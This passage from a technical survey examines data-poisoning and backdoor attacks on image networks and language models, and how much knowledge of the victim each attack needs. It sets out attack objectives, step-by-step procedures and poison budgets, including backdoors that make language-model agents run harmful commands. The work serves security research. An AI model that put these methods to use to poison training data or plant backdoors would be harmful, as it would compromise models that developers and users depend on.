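For five of the eight digit victims and six of the eight face victims, at least one transferred attack did more damage than the white-box attack. The gap was largest for the strongly penalised linear SVM on digits, at 26% for the transferred attack and 9% for the white-box attack. The last column of the table gives the result for whichever substitute worked best, which a real attacker could not know without testing the victim.

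As in the regression experiments, the white-box search missed more damaging poison points because it stopped at a local peak. Suppose that as the poison point moves from its starting position, the victim's error rises to 15%, dips, and then rises to 30%. The white-box attacker follows the victim's true gradient and stops at 15%. A smoother substitute's error may keep rising where the victim's dips, which would lead the black-box attacker close to the 30% peak even though its gradient is less accurate.

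The poisoned digits fit this explanation. Those designed on weakly penalised models hardly differed from the original images, because the search had found a peak close by, while those designed on strongly penalised models had large, visible changes.

It is less clear why the white-box attack on the strongly penalised linear SVM was so weak, since that model should have a smooth loss. An SVM's poisoning gradient is proportional to the weight the learner gives the poison point, and the penalty here kept that weight at or below 0.01. The search may have stopped early because its gains were so small.

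White-box attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, although Demontis and colleagues describe them as giving empirical upper bounds. In their own results, the white-box search against the strongly penalised SVM produced an error of 9%, but the worst case is at least 26% and perhaps much more. An upper bound in the mathematical sense requires a certificate.

### How much the cosine explains

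Under the linear formula, a transferred attack cannot beat a white-box one, because a cosine is never greater than 1. The formula describes one small step with one poison point. A complete attack takes many steps with up to 125 points, and each added point changes the model that the next one influences.

For poisoning attacks, the correlation between gradient alignment and the ratio of black-box to white-box error across pairs of substitutes and victims was 0.31, both on digits and on faces. This is statistically significant, but alignment accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratio. For evasion attacks on digits, the same correlation was 0.91. The better choice of substitute was also different in the paper's evasion experiments, where strongly penalised models worked better on average whatever the victim.

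The correlation may be weak partly because the cosine predicts the gain from moving a poison point, while the ratio compares total errors, including errors the victim made without any poison. If the victim's error is 5% without poison and the white-box attack raises it to 30%, an attack that has no effect still gets a ratio of 0.17.

Limits on feature values also affect transfer, though the derivation ignores them. A pixel, for example, cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. Once the search has pushed many pixels to those limits, two quite different gradients can produce similar poison.

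An attacker also can't compute the alignment without the victim's gradient, so alignment is more useful for explaining a transfer afterwards than for predicting one. The evidence comes from models with two classes and at most 500 clean training examples, so it doesn't show much about how alignment changes as models and datasets grow.

### Predicting transfer between larger models

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) apply the same first-order formula to larger networks, using an approximate Hessian. They use the formula to choose which existing training examples to alter and how. On CIFAR-10, they altered 100 of 45,000 images and repeated the last of the network's ten passes through the training data. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose in all 2,000 trials, and that class was the network's top prediction in 37% of them, up from 10%. The poison transferred only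 weakly between two kinds of image network.

The formula seems to work less well for language models. Rosser and colleagues found its estimates less faithful for these models, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that the method's effects on them shrink as training continues. This is expected, because the formula is an approximation around the current parameters and longer training moves the model further from them.

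*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) predicts, without running an attack, which images are easy to target. One of its measures, a counterpart to gradient size, is the smallest single gradient step on a clean model's parameters that changes its prediction for the image. Another is how consistently clean networks classify the image correctly during training. White-box attacks that altered 1% of CIFAR-10 succeeded 47% of the time on the plane photographs with the most consistent predictions and 94% of the time on those with the least consistent.

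Consistency is a much weaker predictor of success for ordinary targets. Over 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between consistency and the success of the same attack was only −0.14. On a dataset with 200 classes, consistency did not reliably predict success, which Xu and colleagues attribute to networks that had not learned the classes well.

The best evidence that small models can stand in for large ones comes from ordinary data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different selections of text. Selections that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally also did so for a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less computation. On some tasks, this held even when the small model did no better than guessing. The losses of the smallest models, which used 370 times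 less computation, were poor predictors of the large model's losses on two of the six test sets.

An attacker changes a few examples, not the whole selection, and the effects of single examples are harder to predict. Khaddaj and colleagues also estimated how much each training image affects a large image network's loss. Estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller were almost as good as those from the large network itself, but both were weak. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.19 for the smaller networks and 0.21 for the large one.

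Muhamed and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by using LLaMA-3-8B to choose which examples should carry a backdoor trigger, then poisoning nine other language models with the same sets. In one condition, the chosen sets worked better than random sets on other LLaMA models but slightly worse than random on models from other families. Model family was only a rough guide, since some pairs from different families responded to poison more similarly than some pairs of LLaMA models did.

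They also ranked examples by their estimated influence on a model, and the victim's own model never gave the best ranking. With several other models in the comparison, one of them would often do better by luck. But if the victim's own parameters gave the attacker a clear advantage, the victim's model should have given the best ranking at least sometimes.

For smaller text classifiers, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found that BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three related transformer networks, were good substitutes for one another. An LSTM, an older type of network, was generally a worse substitute for them.

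Research on *subliminal learning* comes closer to measuring alignment between language models. A model can acquire a trait from unrelated text if a model with that trait wrote it. An attacker could plant such text as poison, with the writing model as the substitute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracts a direction in a model's internal activity that produces the trait. Pushing a model in this direction makes the planted text easier for it to predict, which is why training on the text teaches the trait. The effect is most reliable when the direction comes from the model that wrote the text. How strongly a direction produces its trait also predicts whether the trait will transfer, with a correlation of 0.75.

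How much of the effect carries over between model families varies. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million sequences of numbers. After training on them, another copy of that Qwen model named cats 57% to 80% of the time. A Llama model trained on them did so a few percent of the time, up from none in 1,000 answers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that an improved ability to count letters didn't transfer from a Qwen model to a Nemotron one. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences passed between small models with different starting parameters, training data and sizes, so some of the effect can carry over even if the attacker doesn't have a copy of the victim's model.

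## Experiments on image-recognition networks

Solving the two-level problem exactly would require retraining the victim's model after every change to the poison, which is too slow for a large image network. From 2018 on, researchers found targeted attacks that avoid most of this retraining. The knowledge an attacker needs depends on the method used in place of retraining.

### Feature collision

Most of an image network's layers turn the pixels into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a final linear layer classifies the image from that list. Researchers also call these numbers features, but in the knowledge tuple they count as part of the model, and X is still the pixels.

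Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced *feature collision*. Suppose the attacker wants the victim to mistake one particular photograph t of a fish for a dog. The attacker takes a photograph b of a dog and looks for a poisoned image p that minimises

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²,

where f is the part of the network that extracts features. The second term keeps p looking like the dog, so an honest person labels it "dog". The first term gives it nearly the same features as the fish. When the victim trains the final layer to call p a dog, the fish usually ends up on the dog side of the boundary as well.

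In the main experiment, the victim kept the feature extractor of InceptionV3, a published network, and trained only a new final layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poisoned image. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the 100% success rate to the final layer having more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), which let it fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

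The attacker knew nothing about the victim's 1,800 clean images and did not need to, because the formula does not contain them. It does contain the feature extractor f, and the attacker had the exact one the victim used. This is the fine-tuning case, in which most of the final parameters exist before the attack. With a different extractor, the poison's features may be far from those of the fish.

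Knowing the extractor helps less if the victim later changes it. In a test on CIFAR-10, the victim started from a known network but retrained every layer. The early layers adapted, which moved the poisoned image's features back among those of its own class. The final boundary hardly turned, whereas it had turned by 23 degrees on average with the frozen extractor. The attacker needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to succeed up to 60% of the time.

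### Designing poison for an unknown network

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's feature extractor can craft a poison image whose features closely match the target's on several substitute networks at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that this transfers poorly to the victim's network. Each network has its own features, so a poison that closely matches the target on the substitutes may not do so on the victim. Matching hundreds of features on each of several networks also leaves visible traces of the target in the poison.

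Their *convex polytope* attack instead surrounds the target with poisoned images. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisoned images' features, then any linear classifier that puts all the poisoned images in one class must put the target there too. Suppose there is only one feature, and the target is a frog with the value 5 on the substitute network. Feature collision gives two poisoned ships the value 5, while the polytope attack gives them 3 and 7. On the victim's network, the values shift a little, and the frog's becomes 5.6. If the colliding ships move to 4.8 and 5.1, a boundary at 5.3 classifies all three images correctly and the attack fails. If the surrounding ships move to 3.4 and 6.5, no single boundary can separate the frog from both.

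Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitutes from six architectures and randomly switched off some neurons at each step to imitate more networks. The victim trained a final layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, five of them poisoned. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any victim architecture, while the polytope attack succeeded nearly half the time or more in most cases. The polytope attack could work even when the substitutes and the victim's extractor shared no training images, although all the images came from CIFAR-10. When the victim retrained all layers, the attack almost never worked unless the attacker surrounded the target in several layers at once.

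Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the two-level problem and approximated the victim's training by looking only two steps ahead:

1. Train 24 copies of a substitute network and stop each at a different stage of training.
2. From each copy, take two more training steps on data that includes the current poison, and measure how close the copy then is to giving the target the wrong label.
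3. Average this over the copies, and adjust the poison to improve the average.
4. Train every copy a little further on clean data, restart any copy that has finished from new random parameters, and repeat.

MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks that the victim trained from scratch. It designs the poison on 24 copies of a network because the attacker doesn't know the victim's random seed. Poison designed on a single network fitted that network at that stage of training and failed on freshly trained ones. The attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned. Poison designed on a ResNet20 network worked more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but poison designed on one of those, VGG13, worked much less often on ResNet20.

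The attacker still needed the training set, because every look-ahead step used it. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement with *gradient matching*. The attacker takes one trained network and computes the gradient that would teach it the wrong label for the target. The attacker then alters the poisoned images, which keep their correct labels, until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. Training on these images then also pushes the victim's model towards the wrong label for the target. The method maximises the cosine between two gradients on the same network, whereas Demontis and colleagues' alignment compares a substitute with the victim.

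An attacker using gradient matching needs only the images to be altered and one set of trained parameters. The attacker can download such parameters for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in under four hours on one graphics processor, and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. When they altered 0.05% of the images, a ResNet-18 network trained from scratch misclassified the target image 80% of the time.

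This result is weaker evidence about substitute data than it seems, because the published networks were trained on ImageNet, the same collection the victim used. The attacker did not have to process the other million images, but the downloaded parameters already reflected them.

Both groups also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded images without revealing how. MetaPoison succeeded more than 15% of the time with as little as 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Gradient matching was tested on one target, and the model ranked the wrong label first in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them. The researchers had uploaded the dataset themselves, so these tests don't show what happens when both the algorithm and the data are unknown.

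Gradient matching is also sensitive to ordinary details of training. Many developers randomly shift, crop and mirror their training images. In a CIFAR-10 test, this cut the attack's success from 100% to 33%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while designing the poison, success rose to 91%. An attacker who makes a good guess at standard practice can therefore succeed without knowing the victim's settings.

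### The same attacks under common conditions

Each of these papers tested its attack differently. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reran the attacks under common conditions, with random targets and usually 100 trials. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

In the transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10, the victim used a frozen extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. The victim then trained a final layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker had either the victim's extractor ("white-box") or a different network ("black-box"). In the from-scratch tests, the victim trained a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The researchers ran similar tests on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

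The table gives success rates in per cent. Bullseye polytope is a later version of the polytope attack in which the attacker tries to put the target at the centre of the poisoned images. The last two rows cover clean-label backdoors.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, same extractor | CIFAR-10, different extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, same extractor | Tiny ImageNet, different extractor | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
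|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Hiding the extractor cut the strongest attack's success to about a tenth. This effect is much larger than most of those in the experiments on small models. The victim had hidden none of its data. The attacker's network had trained on the same CIFAR-100 images as the victim's, and the attacker made the poison from the victim's own fine-tuning images. The benchmark's black-box attacker is therefore grey-box in this report's terms, and the results don't measure how much hiding the data as well would weaken the attack.

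The two from-scratch columns are not directly comparable. On Tiny ImageNet, the victim always used the attacker's architecture, VGG16, whereas on CIFAR-10 the researchers averaged over three architectures, only one of which the attacker had. This may partly explain why bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time on Tiny ImageNet and 2% on CIFAR-10.

Geiping and colleagues reported separate results for the three architectures on the same CIFAR-10 benchmark. They designed the poison first on one ResNet-18 network, then on four, and then on two networks of each architecture.

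| Substitutes | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more substitutes with the same architecture did not improve the attack on VGG11, but including VGG11 among the substitutes more than quadrupled the attack's success. An attacker who can narrow the victim's architecture to a few candidates may therefore lose little by not knowing which one it is.

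The benchmark paper also shows that the effects of other experimental conditions can easily be mistaken for an effect of secrecy. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced feature collision in its original setting, where it succeeded 92% of the time against an older type of network. They then changed one condition at a time. Against a ResNet-18 victim, the attack succeeded only 4% of the time, whether the poison was designed on the older network or on a ResNet-18. The newer network therefore resisted the attack even when the attacker knew its architecture. Knowing the architecture did help with the hidden-trigger backdoor, which succeeded 18% of the time when the attacker knew it and 2% when the attacker did not.

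Knowing the target image also mattered a great deal. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target after the attacker had designed the poison, the success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for the convex polytope attack. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a real car has to allow for changes in angle, light and distance, which usually alter an image more than mirroring does. The knowledge tuple doesn't include the future input, but in this test knowing that input helped the attacker about as much as knowing the right network.

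### One per cent of how many images?

Papers usually state the poisoning budget as a share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the share alone is enough by keeping it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. In this experiment, they ran each attack in its original setting.

| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
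| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

The convex polytope attack seems far more dangerous than the clean-label backdoor with 500 images, but less dangerous with 50,000. One possible reason is that the polytope attack relies on the final layer fitting every poisoned image, which is easier when there are few images. Another is that a network learning a backdoor from scratch may need a certain number of examples of the patch, whatever share of the images they make up.

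When the researchers repeated this test in the common transfer-learning setting, the pattern changed again. The polytope attack's success rate rose from 19% with 500 images to 33% with 2,500, then fell to 4% with 50,000, while feature collision showed no clear trend. Results from small models, often trained on a few hundred examples, therefore can't be scaled up by keeping the poisoned percentage the same. Comparing two attackers with different knowledge is informative only if they poison the same number of examples in training sets of the same size.

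### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate also depends on which images the attacker chooses. In their 2026 reassessment, Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes. They tested each of the 900 attacks on eight newly trained victim networks. The attacks were white-box and altered 1% of the training images.

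The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks came close to it. In 59% of attacks, all eight victim networks gave the target the wrong label, while in 17% at most three did. Difficulty depended on the wrong class as well as the photograph, so the same photograph of a plane could be easy to get mislabelled as one class and hard to get mislabelled as another.

An attacker who wants any one of many images misclassified can pick an easy target, which might help more than knowing the training data better. An attacker with a fixed target, such as a particular face, cannot choose an easier one and may fail even with full knowledge. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report results on the hardest targets, since a security guarantee has to cover the worst case. They tested only white-box attacks, to measure the strongest threat, and cite the benchmark's finding that attacks succeed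 much less often when the attacker has to use substitute models.

The 79% is also much higher than the benchmark's 26% for gradient matching. However, the benchmark used targets from all classes, trained each victim for 200 passes through the data instead of 40, and averaged over three architectures, only one of which the attacker had.

### Backdoors that need no training data

Backdoor attackers have needed much less knowledge from the start. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face-recognition networks without using the victim's model or any of its roughly 600,000 training images. Their attacker is an insider who adds photographs of people with a chosen pattern, such as a pair of glasses, and labels them all as one employee. About 50 such photographs were enough to make the network identify more than 90%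 of images with the pattern as that employee. When the trigger was a single photograph instead of a pattern, five poisoned examples were enough.

The attacker didn't need the data because the labels were false. A photograph of a stranger has nothing in common with the employee's other photographs, so the network can fit its label only by using the trigger pattern. In a clean-label backdoor, the poisoned images belong to the target class. The network can classify them from their natural content, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

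In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured this difference on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the training set. The patch attack BadNets worked 88% of the time with false labels and 3% with correct ones. To reach a success rate above 90% with correct labels, the attacker had to put the patch on 70% of the target class. Other researchers had designed stronger clean-label backdoors, but these required images from the other classes or a model trained on them.

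### Public images in place of the training set

Narcissus reduces that requirement to images of the target class. Someone who uploads photographs of themselves to a face-recognition dataset, for example, has their own pictures but not those of other users. The attacker also knows the general task and can collect public images for it. To attack the "bird" class of CIFAR-10, the attacker proceeds as follows:

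1. Train a substitute network on Tiny ImageNet, after removing any overlap between its classes and the victim's.
2. Train it a little further on images of birds.
3. Search for one faint pattern that, when added to the bird images, makes the substitute more confident that they are birds.
4. Add the pattern to 25 birds and leave their labels alone.
5. After the victim has trained, add the pattern at three times the strength to any image that should pass as a bird.

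In step 3, the attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises the sum of ℓ(f̂(x + δ), bird) over the bird images x, where f̂ is the substitute and no pixel changes by more than 16 of 255 levels. Unlike a randomly chosen patch, this pattern exaggerates the features the network already uses to recognise birds. Zeng and colleagues argue that the pattern depends mostly on what birds have in common and much less on the boundaries with other classes, so the attacker can find it without images from those classes.

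The experiments tested the attack on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and PubFig, which contains photographs of 83 public figures. The last column gives the best result among five other clean-label attacks that used the same number of poisoned images. Some of those attacks had training data from every class.

| Victim's data | Public stand-in | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
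| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 25 of 50,000 | 97% | 6% |
| PubFig | CelebA (celebrity faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 50 of 100,000 | 86% | 4% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack already worked 97% of the time at this budget, so having the whole training set could have added at most three percentage points. Even when the attacker skipped step 2, so that the substitute never trained on the victim's images, the attack worked 86% of the time. The attacker did use bird images to find the pattern in step 3.

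The substitute's architecture also mattered little. Across nine pairings of substitute and victim, drawn from three architectures, the attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. Poison designed on GoogLeNet, the most accurate of the three, did at least as well against every victim as poison designed on the victim's own architecture. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise using the best available network for the task rather than matching the victim's.

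These results are the strongest evidence so far that substitute data can work even when it differs from the real data by more than chance. Xiao and colleagues' substitute PDF files came from the same pool as the victim's, whereas Zeng and colleagues' substitute images came from a different collection and included none of the victim's classes. The substitute images were still similar in kind to the victim's. CelebA and PubFig both contain photographs of famous faces, and Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain small photographs of animals and objects. The experiments therefore do not show that everyday photographs could stand in for medical scans, for example. The attacker also had real images of the class that mattered most.

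Part of Narcissus's success comes from the attacker's ability to change the test image, rather than from the quality of the substitute data. The attacker adds a strong pattern to both the training images and the test image, while attackers using feature collision or gradient matching must leave the test image alone. The figure of 25 images is for unscreened data. A detector that looks for fine-grained noise caught every image with the standard pattern. A smoother pattern got past it about 40% of the time, but the attacker had to poison 0.8% of the training set, or 400 images, for that version to succeed 90% of the time.

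In 2026, Feng and colleagues further reduced the share of the training set that an attacker needs to poison. Their attack, Eminence, uses the region between classes, where training images are so few that a handful of poisoned ones can move the boundary a long way. The attacker uses a substitute network to train a faint trigger that pulls images from this region towards the centre of the target class. Feng and colleagues report success rates of at least 90% with no more than 0.01% of the training set poisoned, which would be five images in CIFAR-10. They also report that the attack transfers well across six architectures.

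They describe white-, grey- and black-box versions, but even the white-box attacker has only a small dataset of their own. Comparing the three versions can therefore show how much knowing the architecture or having a closer substitute helps the attacker, but not how much having the real training set would help.

Comparing poisoning budgets between papers is also unreliable. Feng and colleagues list 7% as the smallest share of poison with which BadNets exceeds 90% success, while Zeng and colleagues measured 88% success with a share 140 times smaller. The two-point difference in success is unlikely to explain the gap in budgets, most of which probably comes from the choice of patch, dataset and training procedure.

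## Experiments on language models

Developers train a language model in stages, and an attacker can know different things at each. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker can read those public pages but doesn't know which ones the developer will keep, and can't inspect the trained parameters because they don't exist yet. In *fine-tuning*, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it a spam filter or an assistant. Those examples may be private, but the starting parameters are often public.

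### Real and proxy data for fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) compared attackers with real and substitute fine-tuning data. Their attacker publishes a pretrained model with a backdoor in its parameters, and the backdoor has to survive when a victim downloads and fine-tunes the model. This is not strictly training-data poisoning, because the victim's data stay clean, but the attacker faces a similar two-level problem, since the final parameters depend on fine-tuning data that the attacker may not have.

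The attacker looks for starting parameters θ that minimise

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ)ᵀ∇L_FT(θ)).

L_P is low when the model gives the attacker's chosen label to any text with the trigger, and L_FT is the victim's fine-tuning loss. If the gradients of L_P and L_FT point in opposite directions, each fine-tuning step weakens the backdoor, so the second term penalises parameters where this happens. An attacker who lacks the victim's data computes L_FT on a proxy dataset for a similar task.

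The victims fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect toxic posts or filter spam. For the strongest version of the attack, the table shows how often the trigger changed the label to the one the attacker wanted. In the last column, the victim used a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

| Task | Attacker's data | Usual settings | Changed settings |
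|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Victim's own | 100% | 63% |
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | 100% | 53% |
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews | 100% | 50% |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 100% | 56% |
| Toxicity | Victim's own | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw comments | 97% | 82% |
| Toxicity | Twitter posts | 100% | 91% |
| Spam | Victim's own | 58% | – |
| Spam | Lingspam emails | 61% | – |

Under the usual settings, proxy data worked almost as well as the victim's own data, but nearly every attack reached 100%, which hid any difference. Under settings that made the backdoor harder to preserve, the attacker with the victim's data did better by 7 to 18 percentage points.

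For spam filtering, proxy data made the attack easier to notice. An unpoisoned model scored 99 on clean emails. The poisoned model scored 98.8 when the attacker had the real data and 68.8 when the attacker had Lingspam as a proxy. A victim who tested the filter would probably reject the second model.

How much the real data helped also depended on the attack. A simpler version, without the gradient penalty, changed 100% of sentiment labels when the attacker had the real data but only 14.5% when the attacker used IMDb reviews instead. Adding the penalty raised the IMDb figure to 99.8%, almost completely making up for the lack of real data.

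### Choosing examples with a substitute model

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction. Developers have collected some of the training examples from users, so an outsider might contribute a few. The attacker wants the model to treat any text that mentions a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive.

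Wan and colleagues chose the examples by first imagining a much simpler victim, a linear classifier that counts words. If x_T is the number of times the phrase occurs and w_T is its weight, the gradient of the loss on an example labelled "positive" is

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + e^(w·x)).

Training raises the phrase's weight most when the phrase occurs often in a text that the classifier rates as negative. The attacker therefore scores each candidate text by how often it contains the phrase, minus the probability that a language model assigns to "positive", with both scaled from 0 to 1. The attacker has no access to the victim's model, so they train a substitute to compute that probability.

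The victim model trained on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets. When 100 of them were poisoned examples with false labels, the model classified 93% of negative texts containing the trigger phrase as positive, averaged over 13 tasks it had not trained on. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the rate was 56% with 100 of them and 78% with 400.

The substitute model helped on only some tasks. When the labels were false, examples chosen at random did better than those chosen by score on new sentiment tasks (84% against 69%) but worse on new toxicity tasks (38% against 71%). Wan and colleagues built the poison from texts in the victim's own training datasets, so the attack was grey-box, although they call it black-box because the attacker lacks the victim's weights. The results therefore provide little evidence about substitute data.

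Choosing examples on which a substitute model has a high loss also makes them easier to detect. Wan and colleagues trained a model briefly on the falsely labelled poison and then removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss. This removed half of the poison, and after retraining the attack's success rate fell to 35%.

### 250 documents at every size tested

Researchers had usually stated the poisoning budget for pretraining, too, as a share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is far more text than an outsider could easily plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter.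 They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, so the clean data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

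The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at about the same point in training, when they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

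A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with 0.1% to 5% poisoned data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell in the same training step, perhaps because the model has to train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps.

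The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor.

One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. In the one-parameter regression, every clean point pulled the slope back towards its original value, but a clean web page gives a language model no evidence about what should follow a rare trigger, so adding more clean pages does little to counteract the poison. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution.

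### What the attacker could ignore

Souly and colleagues used the same kind of poisoned document for every model, and its design did not depend on the other training documents or on the model's size, architecture or parameters. In the tuple notation, the attacker did not need D, M or w, or a substitute for any of them. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can therefore plant this backdoor in a small model or in one twenty times larger with the same number of poisoned documents.

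Souly and colleagues assumed that all the poisoned documents would reach the training set intact. A real attacker can't count on this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that only about 0.13% of attempts to plant a comment on a web page would get it into a training corpus. Souly and colleagues also spread the documents evenly through training and, in the main experiment, measured the backdoor at the end of pretraining, before the fine-tuning that makes a model an assistant.

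*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues against extending the result to more dangerous behaviour. Producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly sending a user's data to someone else, and the largest model tested was far smaller than the most advanced models. The experiments do not show that 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour in one of those more advanced models.

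### More demanding backdoors

Later experiments support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, which tested a backdoor that makes an *agent* (a model that can use software tools) take a hidden action. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the training data. From about 1,000 examples, the backdoor became common, whatever the amount of clean data.

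In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command. They assumed that the attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but did not know the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the rest of the data or the format of the finished agent's conversations. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents.

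The backdoor survived the clean training. With 0.1% poison, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts for one kind of trigger, but on only 10% for another. The smallest model did so on 13% and 2%, respectively. The backdoor was barely visible right after pretraining and appeared once fine-tuning had taught the model the format of an agent's conversations. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know that format, because the developer will teach it to the model.

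However, this experiment used far more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues' experiments did. Hu and colleagues' figures imply that 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows that larger models were more vulnerable but does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the clean data grows.

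Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the name "Michael", and each answer was a 19th-century bird name no longer in use. Afterwards, when a prompt mentioned Michael, the model answered general questions in a 19th-century manner 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from people with other names, answered with modern bird names, to the training data raised the figure to 72%.

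Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the clean examples which feature of the prompt matters. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so a model trained only on that data can learn to associate the old-fashioned answers with the task of naming birds. When the training data also includes normal answers to the same task for other people, only the name explains the difference. Unrelated clean data alone did not have this effect.

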